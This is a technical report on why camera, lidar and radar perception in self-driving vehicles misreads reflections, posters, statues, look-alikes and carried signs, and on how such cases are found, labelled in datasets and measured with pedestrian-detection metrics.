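# Ambiguous objects in autonomous driving: reflections, pictures and look-alikes that mislead learned perception

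## Why ambiguous scenes mislead learned classifiers

A self-driving vehicle relies mostly on learned models to work out what is around it from sensor data. These programs learn what a bus looks like from many labelled examples rather than from rules written by engineers. They handle ordinary traffic well but do worse with ambiguous objects, whose appearance fits more than one interpretation of the scene. A tall building with a lit clock face can resemble the front of a tram. A life-size person on a poster has the outline, clothes and face of a pedestrian. A shop window can reflect a car that is on the other side of the street. Such ambiguity occurs without anyone trying to deceive the vehicle, because cities are full of posters, plate glass and odd cargo.

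Ambiguous scenes can make a perception system report an object that is not there (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Braking hard for a false positive can cause a rear-end collision. Crude fixes for one error tend to increase the other. For example, a model that has learned to ignore people on posters may also ignore a real person standing in front of a poster.

### From sensor to steering

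*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent et al., 2025), a survey from the Technical University of Munich, divides driving software into sensing, perception, planning and control. In perception, a detector first marks objects in the sensor data and gives each a class and a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that need not equal the chance of being right. A tracker then links detections over time, so that a pedestrian keeps the same identity from frame to frame, and a prediction module estimates where each tracked object will go. The planner then chooses a path and a speed, and the control module turns them into steering and braking.

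Stratil and colleagues point out that this arrangement lets detection errors propagate. The detector typically passes only a box and a class to the tracker, and no later step rechecks the image. If the detector labels a clock tower as a tram, the tracker follows a tram, the prediction module computes where a tram could be in three seconds, and the planner leaves room for it.

The information available to a detector depends on its sensors. A camera records the colour and brightness of the light that arrives from each direction. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, called returns. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a return that arrives 200 nanoseconds after its pulse has travelled 60 metres out and back, from a surface 30 metres away. Many returns together form a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points on nearby surfaces. Radar sends out radio waves,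 whose reflections give distance and direction, according to the sensor guide in *TURBO* (2025). It also measures relative velocity through the Doppler effect, the change in frequency that motion causes, as *3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation from LiDAR Point Clouds* (2025) explains.

The robotaxi company Waymo combines data from cameras, lidar and radar into one account of the scene, which is known as sensor fusion. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo assigns geometry to lidar, signs and signal colours to cameras, and velocity and bad weather to radar, and concludes that cameras alone cannot support full autonomy at scale. Waymo has a stake in that conclusion because it built its fleet around lidar and radar as well, but the division of labour follows from the physics of the sensors, and few people dispute it.

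Some developers no longer keep the modules separate. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes how Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are moving to end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo told Axios that such networks do not meet its safety standard on their own. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets out a design that trains the parts jointly but still produces explicit objects, with a separate layer to check each proposed path. For ambiguous objects, the choice between these designs probably matters less than it seems. An end-to-end network doesn't have to label an object a "tram", which eases one of the difficulties below, but it gets the same flat images and has the same shortage of unusual scenes. It also gives engineers no label from which to work out why it braked for, say, a clock tower.

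### Four kinds of ambiguity

A red octagon in a camera image may be a working stop sign or a shop logo of the same shape and colour. Such a logo is a look-alike, an object that resembles another class but means something different for driving. Few look-alike cases are on public record. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of reported failures, lists an October 2020 case in which Tesla's Autopilot mistook red letters on a flag for red traffic lights. *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving Tech Keeps Getting Fooled by the Moon*, a notice from the University of Central Florida, gives the moon and Burger King signs as further examples.

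The octagon could instead be printed on something, which would make it a depiction. Depictions are pictures or models of objects, including posters, statues and mannequins. Examples include the cyclists on the back of a van in MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types* and the film actors on a London bus in a second-hand report, Antena 3's *O mașină fără șofer a frânat brusc*.

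A mirror image shows a real object where it does not stand, because a surface such as a shopfront reflects it. In a guide to its perception system, Waymo (2021) describes a stop sign reflected in a storefront and another pictured in an advertisement on the back of a bus, and says that lidar can help distinguish both from a standing sign.

A stop sign on the bed of a truck, on its way to a road crew, is a real stop sign, so "stop sign" is the correct class, but no driver should obey it. The blog post *Tesla vs. Stoplights* (2021) shows a car's display on which traffic lights keep appearing on the road ahead because the truck in front is carrying traffic lights. The post concedes that one can argue the computer was right.

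Sorting the cases this way is useful because a remedy for one kind may not work for another. Distance measurements can expose a flat poster, but they don't help with the lights on the truck, which are as solid as any others. The errors also differ. Depictions and mirror images produce phantoms, which are objects the perception system reports where there is nothing solid. With cargo and most look-alikes, a solid object is present, and the error is in its class or in what the class is taken to imply.

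### The depth that a camera loses

Five causes make these scenes hard for a learned classifier, and the simplest is optical. In the simplest model of a lens, a point at height Y and distance Z lands on the image at y = fY/Z, where f is the focal length. Doubling both Y and Z leaves y unchanged. A person 1.7 metres tall at 20 metres therefore covers as many rows of pixels as a 0.85-metre-tall picture of that person at 10 metres, and a single image does not record the distance that would tell them apart. Vision researchers call recovering a three-dimensional world from a flat image an ill-posed inverse problem, because many different scenes produce the same image. The essay *Computer vision is badly defined* cites the phrase from the first lecture of a Harvard course.

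A network can still estimate depth from regularities in its training data, for example that adults vary little in height and that texture looks finer farther away. The estimates are often good, but a picture of a street contains the same cues as the street itself. For *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025), Yao, Liu and colleagues assembled almost 3,000 scenes with wall paintings, printed pictures, video screens, holograms and mirrors. Models that work from one image gave false depth to the pictures and the replayed video. Stereo methods, which compare two camera views, failed on glass and mirrors instead.

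While building the dataset, the team ran Depth Anything V2, a widely used single-image model, to get depth values for videos from the web, and found its output inside the illusions completely wrong. They had to mark the illusions by hand and replace the depth there with a flat plane fitted to the surrounding wall or floor. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) collects 468 photographs of similar illusions to measure the same failure, in which learned expectations override flat geometry. Only about 8 per cent of those photographs show billboards or the like, and much of the rest are chalk drawings and murals, so neither collection shows how often a car on an ordinary street meets the problem.

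### A clock tower and a closed list

Classifiers answer from a fixed list. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) puts the usual arrangement formally: a function turns the image into a belief over a fixed set of labels, and the system reports the label with the highest value. To get there, the network computes one raw score per class, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

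p(class) = e^(score of that class) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

In a hypothetical example, a vehicle approaches a clock tower at dusk, and its classifier has three possible classes.

| Class | Score | e^score | Softmax output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.54 |
| Building | 1.6 | 4.95 | 0.37 |
| Bus | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.09 |

The system reports a tram. The correct label, building, came a fairly close second, but a planner that receives only the top label can't use that information. Because of a gap of only 0.4 between two raw scores, the vehicle expects an object that can move off along rails instead of one that will stay where it is.

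Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, because its outputs depend only on the differences between them. Subtracting 5 from every score, to get −3.0, −3.4 and −4.8, leaves the outputs at 0.54, 0.37 and 0.09. If low raw scores mean that the object resembles nothing on the list, that information is lost. An output of 0.54 for "tram" shows only that tram scored higher than the other classes, so the object may not look much like a tram. Many detectors reduce this problem by adding a background class or scoring each class separately, which makes "none of these" a possible answer, but an unfamiliar object may still be assigned to a listed class.

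Public reports describe how classifiers with a fixed list of categories can mislabel vehicles. The Drive, a motoring site, reviewed recordings of an earlier Tesla system that had five vehicle categories (car, minivan, light truck, truck and bus). Labels jumped from one category to another, and two cameras sometimes classified the same vehicle differently. Tangermann, in *Guess Again*, describes a Tesla behind a horse-drawn carriage whose screen switched between several wrong identifications, including a van with a pedestrian behind it and a truck driving backwards. The AI Incident Database lists the episode as *Incident 398*, dated August 2022. Both accounts are based on what the software displayed, which does not establish that the car would have braked or steered wrongly.

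*Autonomous Last-mile Delivery Vehicles in Complex Traffic Environments* (2020) describes a delivery vehicle that encountered an electric bicycle with a long stick attached, a combination its software had not learned. On such a first encounter, the vehicle could get stuck on the road. The developers later created a new category and labelled existing data by hand to train the software on it. This method works, but it must be repeated for each new kind of object.

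### What networks pick up from training data

A classifier needs examples to learn a new category, and these are scarce. *WOD-E2E* (2025) presents a Waymo dataset of difficult driving scenes. For this dataset, an automated search for rare scenarios in recorded driving kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent of the data. Human reviewers then discarded about seven in ten of the candidates, which left 0.03 per cent. The remaining data includes many kinds of difficult scenes, so posters and reflections can account for only part of it.

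When an object is rare in the training data, a network can learn to mistake it for a more common look-alike. A network trained on thousands of trams and a handful of clock towers lowers its average training error by answering "tram" whenever something tall with rows of windows rises at the end of a street, but this makes it more likely to misclassify a clock tower. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes such cases as out-of-distribution, meaning that their statistics differ from those of the data the developers collected, and gives the example of a car whose data come only from sunny days. A company can fill that gap by driving in the rain, but it cannot collect examples of every strange thing a truck might carry.

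For some years the common view was that image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape. This view rests on an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, who gave networks images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks mostly classified these images by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the borrowed textures also carried colour and pieces of outline, and that they covered the background as well as the object, so texture cues took up more of the image.

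One test removes one cue at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. ResNet-50, an older standard network, kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy when texture was smoothed away. It kept 83 per cent when each image was cut into a three-by-three grid and the tiles were shuffled, which spoils the overall outline but leaves many parts intact. A six-by-six grid breaks up the parts too, and the network then kept only 28 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for human participants. The network therefore relies more on local shape, meaning the parts of an object, than on texture or the arrangement of those parts. A clock tower and a tram seen head-on share many parts, such as rows of windows, two long vertical edges and a bright disc.

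It is less clear how far this applies to a current vehicle. With a modern training recipe, the same ResNet-50 kept 62 per cent under the fine shuffle, and a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65, so much of the weakness came from the older models' training. Burgert and colleagues also picked most of their images because a ResNet-50 already classified them with high confidence, and they tested everyday categories, not street scenes. The order of the effects seems more likely than the percentages to hold for a road detector.

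The remaining cause is the labels, which a better network would not fix. The class "person" does not specify whether the person is solid. An annotator who sees a picture of a cyclist on a van can defensibly label it "cyclist" or leave it unmarked. *Computer vision is badly defined* raises the same question about a drawing of a bus. If the boxes include pictures, the detector learns to count them as real objects; otherwise it has to separate two things that may differ only at the edge of the poster. *Vulnerable road user detection* (2019) lists reflections, clothes in shop windows and large advertisements as sources of false pedestrian detections. Calling those detections false requires knowing whether a body is actually there, which the class list does not record. A detector can therefore output "person" at 0.98, be right by the standard of its training data, and still cause the vehicle to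 brake for a picture.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the observation, and epistemic uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge. Suitable training data could reduce only the epistemic kind. Researchers have formulas for both, but a rough test can distinguish them in most cases. If a well-informed person could resolve the ambiguity from the same sensor data, the uncertainty is mainly epistemic.

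By that test, uncertainty about look-alikes is mostly epistemic at close range. A person can tell a clock tower from a tram in a sharp photograph, so the image holds enough information and the network has not learned to use it. When the tower is far away and only a dozen pixels wide, the uncertainty becomes aleatoric. For depictions it is also mostly epistemic, because a poster usually has a visible border or a bus around it. The exception is a picture that fills the camera's view. For mirror images the uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, because a clean reflection looks like the real object, and if the edge of the glass is out of view, a single image may contain nothing to distinguish the two. For objects whose meaning depends on context, it is epistemic almost by definition. The traffic lights on the truck were in plain view, but the system had not learned what a loaded truck implies.

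Which kind of uncertainty an ambiguous scene causes depends on the vehicle's sensors, because adding a second sensor changes the observation. The distinction also assumes that the model registers some uncertainty. A detector that has learned to classify painted cyclists as real ones will report neither kind.

### How people manage

People resolve many of these scenes by noticing that they are confused and looking again at the doubtful detail. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* describes a 2018 experiment with a detector that could not look again. Amir Rosenfeld, Richard Zemel and John Tsotsos pasted an elephant into a picture of a living room that the detector had handled correctly. The detector then labelled a chair as a couch and missed objects it had found before, some of them far from the elephant. It identified the elephant correctly in some trials,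 labelled it a sheep in others, and sometimes missed it entirely. Tsotsos attributed these errors to the one-way flow of information in such networks, where an early error affects every later step.

Waymo's vehicles now have something like a second look at a scene, because they combine sensor data over time and run a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, alongside a fast perception network. In the company's example, a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane. The geometry permits driving on, but the slower model can provide a reason to turn around. However, Waymo says that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own, so they may not help when a figure appears twenty metres ahead.

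People misread ambiguous scenes too. Yao and colleagues chose illusions of a kind that makes flat things look three-dimensional to people. In Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015), a reporter and the roboticist Manuela Veloso look across a Brooklyn street at desks and lamps that seem to hang inside the building opposite but are reflections of furniture on the near side. Veloso says that robots find this kind of thing hard, and the reporter admits that he does too. People also see faces in toast, but the reporter notes that other people can understand such a mistake because they share the visual system that produced it, whereas a network can make errors that no person would. People often disagree about what they see, as *Computer vision is badly defined* observes, yet they act on those perceptions fairly successfully. For example, a driver who cannot tell a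 mannequin from a pedestrian at fifty metres can slow down and decide at thirty.

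## Finding ambiguous objects and labelling them

Developers who want a detector to handle mannequins, posters and shop windows need labelled images of them. Recorded driving contains few such scenes, and developers cannot search for kinds of objects they have not thought of. Labelling is also difficult because the usual list of classes has no category for a printed picture of a person.

### Listing hazards in advance

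One way to think up cases comes from the process industries, where engineers have used HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) since the 1970s. They take each property of a plant, such as the flow through a pipe, and pair it with guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse". For each pair, they work out what the deviation would mean and what harm it could do. For example, "more flow" might mean that a valve is stuck, which could overfill a tank. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the same procedure to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* (2015).

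Their model follows light from its source, through the air, to the objects in a scene and on into the camera and the algorithm. They divided this path into seven locations and described them with 52 parameters, such as the number of light sources or the texture of an object. Of their 17 guide words, seven are standard, including "more" (a larger quantity than expected) and "other than" (a complete substitution). The rest cover space and time, such as "behind" and "faster". Pairing every parameter with every guide word gives 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. Some had no sensible reading and others had several, so the final list has 947 entries. The work took nine experts a year, according to a short account by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger.

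Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) adapted the list to stereo vision in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*. The row below, from their version, is about mirrors.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Light source |
| Parameter | Number |
| Guide word | As well as |
| Meaning | Mirrors create false additional light sources |
| Consequence | A light appears where it does not stand |
| Hazard | The algorithm confuses the light's position |
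| Example to look for | A candle on a table with a large mirror right behind it |

A stereo algorithm looks for each point of the left image along a single line of the right image, called the epipolar line. If the candle flame and its reflection both lie on that line, the algorithm can match one with the other and compute a depth where there is no object. The entry is generic, and Zendel and colleagues suggest rewording entries for the specific task. On a street, the candle could become a red traffic light and the mirror a glass office front. The test image would then have to show both lights, with a label marking the real one.

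Look-alikes turn up in the same way. Another row pairs "more" with the size of an object. An object that is larger than expected may be closer in size to another kind of object than to its own. In the matching test image, two similar objects of different sizes cover the same image area because the larger one is farther away. A third row pairs "more" with the texture of a light source, and covers a lamp that causes false detections by projecting a pattern onto a surface.

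Some evidence suggests that the listed hazards are real. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* compared nine stereo algorithms on several public datasets, and the algorithms tended to do badly on the images with listed hazards. This result concerns depth, however, and may not carry over to classification errors. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) points out weaknesses in the HAZOP method, which depends heavily on the skill of its analysts and can produce an unmanageable number of combinations.

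Testing is also slower than listing. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) started from a list that had grown to 1,470 entries and kept 954 of them as relevant to safety, but implemented only eight kinds of image change. Each entry describes what safety standards call a triggering condition, a circumstance that makes a system behave hazardously although no part is broken. The entry doesn't include how often that circumstance occurs on real roads, so a team still has to look for it there.

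### Searching recorded driving

In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) measured how well current models can find rare objects in recorded driving. Their dataset combines 423,798 images from eleven older driving datasets, and annotators searched every image for 90 rare classes. They spent more than a minute on each image, or over 7,000 hours in total, across eight months. In the 344,966 images outside the test set, 30 of the classes appear in fewer than 250 images each, and some appear in fewer than 50.

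Earlier collections of rare scenes, such as CODA, picked out promising images first and labelled only those. Embacher and colleagues avoided this filtering step because a filter built around predefined objects can discard difficult examples that nobody foresaw. A filter that selects images with low confidence scores would also miss some difficult examples, such as a painted cyclist that the detector classifies as real with high confidence.

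Several of the 90 classes are ambiguous objects as this report defines them. Statues of cows, deer, elephants, horses and lions are depictions. Temporarily invalid road signs and bicycles on car roofs are real objects whose meaning depends on their surroundings.

A search starts from a written description or five sample images. A model turns the query and each stored image into a list of numbers, and the program ranks the images by how closely their numbers match the query's. Embacher and colleagues score the ranking by average precision. At each rank where a correct image appears, they calculate the share of images up to that rank that are correct, and then they average these shares. If the dataset holds three images of a lion statue and they appear at ranks 1, 4 and 10, the shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average precision is 0.6, or 60 per cent.

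The best model without extra training, NARADIO, averaged 14.27 per cent over all classes with written queries and 8.31 per cent with sample images. Extra training on SearchAD raised another model, BLIP2, from 9.14 to 12.06 per cent with written queries. BLIP2 did much worse on small objects, reaching 13.51 per cent on the largest third of the objects and 1.45 per cent on the smallest third, so ambiguous objects at a distance are likely to be hard to find.

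Results on the ambiguous classes varied a lot. NARADIO scored 13.93 per cent on lion statues, 6.59 on horse statues, 0.27 on elephant statues, 0.13 on temporarily invalid signs and 0.05 on bicycles carried on a roof. The classes are tiny, so I would not read much into any single score. Seven of the eight models scored about 33.3 per cent on deer statues, which is what a model gets if it ranks one of three correct images first and the other two very low.

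When the query was a live cow, all eight search models returned at least one traffic sign with a cow on it among their first five results. In NARADIO's first 50 results, queries for cows brought up animal signs more often than queries for animal signs did. The search models therefore confuse depictions with the real thing, much as detectors do. A team that wants pictures of cows can use this confusion by searching for live cows and keeping the depictions that come back.

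Other tools start from a model's errors instead of a list of classes. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, 2023) presents AdaVision. A user describes a group of images in words, such as "stop sign", and marks a few of the results as passes or failures for the model under test. The tool then retrieves more images that resemble the failures. It searches general web images, but the same loop could run on driving data. Zendel's doctoral thesis, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), uses classifiers that recognise visual hazards to preselect frames from raw recordings.

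A systematic search can also find cases that nobody writing a checklist would think of. RSIP Vision's *ICCV Daily 2023*, a conference magazine, describes one found with PromptAttack, a method that Jan Hendrik Metzen presented. VGG16, an older network, mistook small orange minivans for snowplows in 25 per cent of samples that showed them from behind in front of a snowy forest. A newer network, ConvNeXt-B, classified 99 per cent of the same samples correctly, so a list of one network's failures may be of little use for another.

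### Three ways to label a poster

Suppose the search finds a bus shelter poster showing a life-size person. An annotator can leave the figure unmarked so that it counts as background, draw an ignore region around it, or give it its own class, such as "depiction".

The choice affects training because a detector learns from boxes within the images. Boxes on labelled people are examples of "person", and boxes elsewhere are examples of background. An unmarked poster therefore becomes an example of background, and training lowers its "person" score. This is correct for the poster, but it may also lower the scores of real people.

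Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, ran an experiment that bears on this risk, although it did not involve posters. They deleted a quarter of the pedestrian labels from their training data, so that real people could serve as examples of background. The miss rate of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, rose from 9.4 to 11.7 per cent. This rate is the share of pedestrians the detector misses, averaged over several levels of false positives. Training on only three quarters of the data gave 10.0 per cent, so most of the harm came from the contradictory labels rather than the loss of examples. For another detector, R-FCN, the same deletion raised the miss rate by 1.7 points with ordinary training and by 3.0 points when training concentrated on the examples with the largest errors, which are likely to include posters.

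If a poster of a person is marked as an ignore region, training takes no background examples from that area, so the detector doesn't learn to treat the poster as either a person or background. Detections there don't affect the detector's score. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) took this approach in *CityPersons*, telling annotators to search each image for "fake humans", including people on posters, statues, mannequins and reflections in mirrors or windows, and to mark them as ignore regions. The dataset has 5,000 images with about 35,000 people and 13,172 ignore regions. WiderPerson, another pedestrian dataset, also uses ignore regions for such figures.

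Keeping ignore regions out of the background examples improves detectors. It lowered the miss rate by 1.33 points in Zhang and colleagues' test on the older Caltech dataset, and from 10.9 to 9.4 per cent in the EuroCity tests. But neither result gives much support for ignoring posters. The Caltech regions contain crowds and figures that annotators were unsure about, and the EuroCity regions contain tiny, doubtful or crowded people. Many of these are real pedestrians, so it helps not to train the detector to treat them as background.

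The EuroCity Persons dataset contains over 238,200 people in 47,300 images from 31 European cities. Its annotators put depictions, such as large posters, and reflections, such as those in shop windows, into one separate class. They label a person behind glass as a real person and add a special tag, so at a shop window they have to decide whether a figure is standing inside or is a reflection from the street. If they are unsure of the class, they mark an ignore region.

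If depictions have their own class, a detector can learn to label them as depictions instead of having to choose between "person" and background. A test with cyclists and other riders suggests that adding a class can help. When Braun and colleagues added riders as a second class, the miss rate for pedestrians fell from 11.0 to 10.3 per cent under a rule that counts a rider labelled "pedestrian" as an error. The benefit may well be smaller for depictions, because a bicycle helps distinguish a rider from a pedestrian, while a person on a poster can have every visible part of a pedestrian.

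A team can also convert the separate class into background or ignore regions with a few lines of code, whereas reversing either conversion would require annotators to review the images again. This makes the separate class the best of the three options for most purposes. However, EuroCity's version groups posters with reflections, and a remedy that works for one may fail for the other.

Newer datasets still do not share one rule. In SearchAD, a dog or a ball on a poster is a negative example, in effect ordinary background. A three-dimensional dummy of a dog counts as a dog, but a statue of a lion belongs to a class for statues. None of the 90 classes is for mannequins, people on posters or reflections. The question does not arise in Waymo's WOD-E2E because, as Embacher and colleagues note, its annotations describe whole scenarios.

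### One hundred detections, scored three ways

A hypothetical test set has 50 images, which together show 100 real pedestrians and 40 people on posters. A detector reports 100 people, of which 80 are real pedestrians, 8 are people on posters and 12 are other things, such as litter bins and tree trunks. Precision is the share of scored detections that are correct, and false positives per image (FPPI) is the number of false positives divided by the number of images.

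| Label for the posters | Correct | False positives | Not scored | Precision | FPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary background | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 0.40 |
| Ignore region | 80 | 12 | 8 | 87% | 0.24 |
| Own class, strict scoring | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 0.40 |
| Own class, lenient scoring | 80 | 12 | 8 | 87% | 0.24 |

The detector is the same in every row, and a vehicle using it would brake for the same eight posters. Strict scoring counts those detections as errors, and lenient scoring leaves them out. Braun and colleagues use strict scoring because of what the errors would mean in a vehicle, but point out that their labels also allow lenient scoring. Only the separate class shows that 8 of the 40 posters, or 20 per cent, fooled the detector. If the posters are labelled as ordinary background, those eight errors can't be distinguished from errors on other background objects, such as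 litter bins.

The miss rate is 20 per cent in every row because the detector misses 20 of the 100 real pedestrians. But researchers usually compare detectors at an equal FPPI, and the label affects that comparison. With ignore regions, the team could lower the confidence threshold until the FPPI rose from 0.24 back to 0.40. The detector would probably then find some of the pedestrians it had missed, so its published miss rate would improve even though it still reported people on posters.

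### Wrong labels

The result is worse if annotators label all 40 posters as people. The test set then appears to contain 140 people, and the eight detections on posters count as correct, which raises precision to 88 per cent. The 32 posters that the detector correctly ignored count as misses, which, added to the 20 real misses, gives a miss rate of 52/140, or 37 per cent. A detector that reported every poster as a person would score better on this test than one that reported none.

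Wrong labels of this sort seem to do more damage in training than random ones, even when there are fewer of them. Braun and colleagues added false pedestrian boxes to their training data in two ways. Randomly placed boxes had little effect. The average miss rate stayed at 9.4 per cent when they equalled 20 per cent of the real boxes and rose to 9.9 per cent at 50 per cent. In the other test, they labelled the 11,000 highest-scoring false positives from a half-trained detector as people. These equalled about 10 per cent of the real pedestrians, and the miss rate rose to 12.7 per cent. They probably included badly placed boxes around real people, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of posters and reflections.

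Ordinary quality control can miss such errors. EuroCity allowed missed people and invented people to reach 1 per cent each of the annotated number, and a later check found that about 0.7 per cent were missed. SearchAD required accuracy above 98 per cent for each batch, which Embacher and colleagues verified on a random tenth of the data. These limits are strict for common objects, but if posters make up 1 per cent of the objects in a batch, annotators can get every poster wrong and still pass. Checking rare cases requires a separate sample drawn from posters and shop windows.

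Automatic labelling can also split one kind of object into several classes. OpenAD, a driving dataset with 206 automatically generated classes, has separate classes called "Traffic cone", "Cone", "Cones" and "Construction Cone", according to Embacher and colleagues. A detector that labels a traffic cone "cone" could lose points even though it identified the object correctly.

### When annotators disagree

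The labelling described so far gives each object one label, even when annotators disagree. A soft label records how their answers were split. If six of ten annotators call a figure in a shop window a person and four call it a reflection, the soft label is 0.6 for "person" and 0.4 for "reflection", whereas a hard label would record only "person".

Soft labels change what a detector learns. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is

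loss = −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

where q is the label's value for "person" and p is the detector's score for it. With a hard label, q is 1, and the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1. With q = 0.6, the loss is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.67. A score of 0.98 gives a loss of 1.58. Training thus pushes the detector away from near-certainty about figures that divided the annotators.

A split between annotators is useful only if it reflects something in the image, rather than slips such as clicking the wrong button or looking too briefly. If each annotator makes a random slip 5 per cent of the time, the chance that four or more of ten slip on the same object is about 1 in 1,000. Random slips are therefore unlikely to produce a 6–4 split on any given object, but they would still produce about 200 such splits in a dataset of 200,000 objects. A team can check the doubtful images by showing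 them to ten new people, who should mostly agree if the first split came from random slips and split again if the object is ambiguous.

Annotators can also disagree about the labelling rules. If a van has a picture of a cyclist on it, half the annotators may answer "cyclist" only because nobody told them whether pictures count. A second group would split as well, so repeating the question doesn't help. It helps to ask separately what the object looks like and whether it is physically there. If everyone answers "a cyclist" and "no", the ambiguity was in the instructions rather than the image.

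Annotators who label the figure in the shop window may still disagree about whether anyone is there. Later frames or lidar returns might show that it is a reflection. The team then has two correct labels for different purposes. The hard label, "reflection", is right for judging whether the vehicle interpreted the scene correctly. The soft label is a fair target for a detector that sees only the one camera image, because it records how uncertain the answer is from that image alone.

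Routine agreement checks don't measure doubt about what an object is. Braun and colleagues had three more people relabel 1,000 unobstructed pedestrians, but compared only the positions of the boxes and the directions the bodies faced. The box edges deviated by less than 1.4 pixels on average for figures up to 200 pixels tall. Every figure in the sample was already labelled "pedestrian", so the check could not measure how often people disagree about whether a figure is a person.

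Having ten people label every image in a dataset the size of SearchAD would take more than 70,000 hours at SearchAD's pace of a minute per image. It would be faster to have two people label each image and add more only where the two disagree or where the image contains a poster, a statue or a large pane of glass. The second condition matters because two people in a hurry can easily make the same mistake about a convincing reflection.

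## Measuring how often detectors are fooled

Once a test set has labels, researchers can count a detector's errors. Pedestrian benchmarks express the count as two rates. Both depend on a confidence threshold c, because scoring discards every detection with a confidence score below c:

miss rate(c) = FN / (TP + FN)

FPPI(c) = FP / number of images

FN is the number of labelled people the detector misses, TP the number it finds, and FP the number of false positives. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between its box and a labelled person's box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. If several detections match the same person, the highest-scoring one counts as correct and the others count as false positives.

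Lowering c lets more detections through, so the miss rate falls and the FPPI rises. To rank detectors by a single number, researchers read off the miss rate at nine FPPI levels, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, and take the geometric mean:

log-average miss rate = exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) / 9]

If there were only three levels, with miss rates of 20, 10 and 5 per cent, the result would be 10 per cent, a little below the ordinary average of 11.7 per cent.

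### What the average hides

Rare confusions barely change a detector's overall miss rate. Suppose a test set contains 20,000 pedestrians, 100 of whom stand in front of a poster, and at a given confidence threshold a detector misses 8 per cent of each group. Its developers then retrain it to ignore posters, and it starts to miss all 100 of the pedestrians in front of them. At the same threshold, it now misses 1,692 people instead of 1,600, so its miss rate rises from 8.0 to 8.46 per cent. Anyone comparing the two scores would see a slightly worse detector, but not that it now misses every pedestrian in front of a poster.

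The usual test can also leave out people who are important to detect. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) shows a street scene from CityPersons in which the standard rules exclude a pedestrian directly in front of the car. Those rules select people by their height in pixels and by how much of the body is visible, so someone who is close but partly hidden can be left out. Feifel and colleagues instead put clearly visible pedestrians at least 190 pixels tall into a separate foreground group. With their camera, a pedestrian 190 pixels tall is about 22 metres away, which is the distance they calculate for an emergency stop from 30 km/h on a slippery road.

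### From images to hours of driving

At 10 images a second, a camera records 36,000 images an hour, so a rate of 0.01 false positives per image (FPPI) means 360 false detections an hour before tracking filters any out. An FPPI of 0.01 is the strictest of the nine levels in the standard average miss rate. The most lenient, an FPPI of 1, would mean 36,000 false detections an hour. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) extended the range down to 0.0001, or 3.6 an hour, because they expected stricter settings to matter more as detectors improved.

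In 2018, Braun and colleagues reported that state-of-the-art detectors found about 90 per cent of pedestrians at 0.1 to 0.3 false positives per image (FPPI). At 10 images a second, that means 3,600 to 10,800 false detections an hour. They argued that such detectors could still be useful in cars, since several production vehicles already used camera-based person detection. Detection improves at close range, reaching 97 per cent at 25 metres in their daytime tests. A vehicle can also check other sensors and discard detections that appear to float above the road or would have to be four metres tall. In an older study they cite, tracking removed up to 37 per cent of false positives, a reduction that would bring 360 an hour down to about 227.

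These are counts of detections, and one object can produce several. The 360 could be 360 unrelated flickers of a tenth of a second each, or twelve posters that each fooled the detector for three seconds. A tracker that waits for a few consecutive detections would remove the flickers but keep the detections of posters. The 37 per cent reduction therefore probably overstates how much tracking helps with depictions, which look much the same from one image to the next.

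### What fooled pedestrian detectors in 2016 and 2018

Braun and colleagues tested four detectors on the daytime images of their EuroCity Persons dataset. The standard test covers pedestrians taller than 40 pixels and less than 40 per cent hidden. One harder test covers small pedestrians, between 30 and 60 pixels tall, and another covers people who are 40 to 80 per cent hidden. The table gives log-average miss rates in per cent. The version of Faster R-CNN tested works on enlarged images.

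| Test | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | SSD | R-FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.1 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| Small | 17.1 | 17.8 | 20.5 | 19.6 |
| Partly hidden | 33.9 | 37.0 | 42.0 | 44.0 |

In the hypothetical example above, missing every person in front of a poster changes a detector's score by about as much as the gap between the best two detectors on the standard test.

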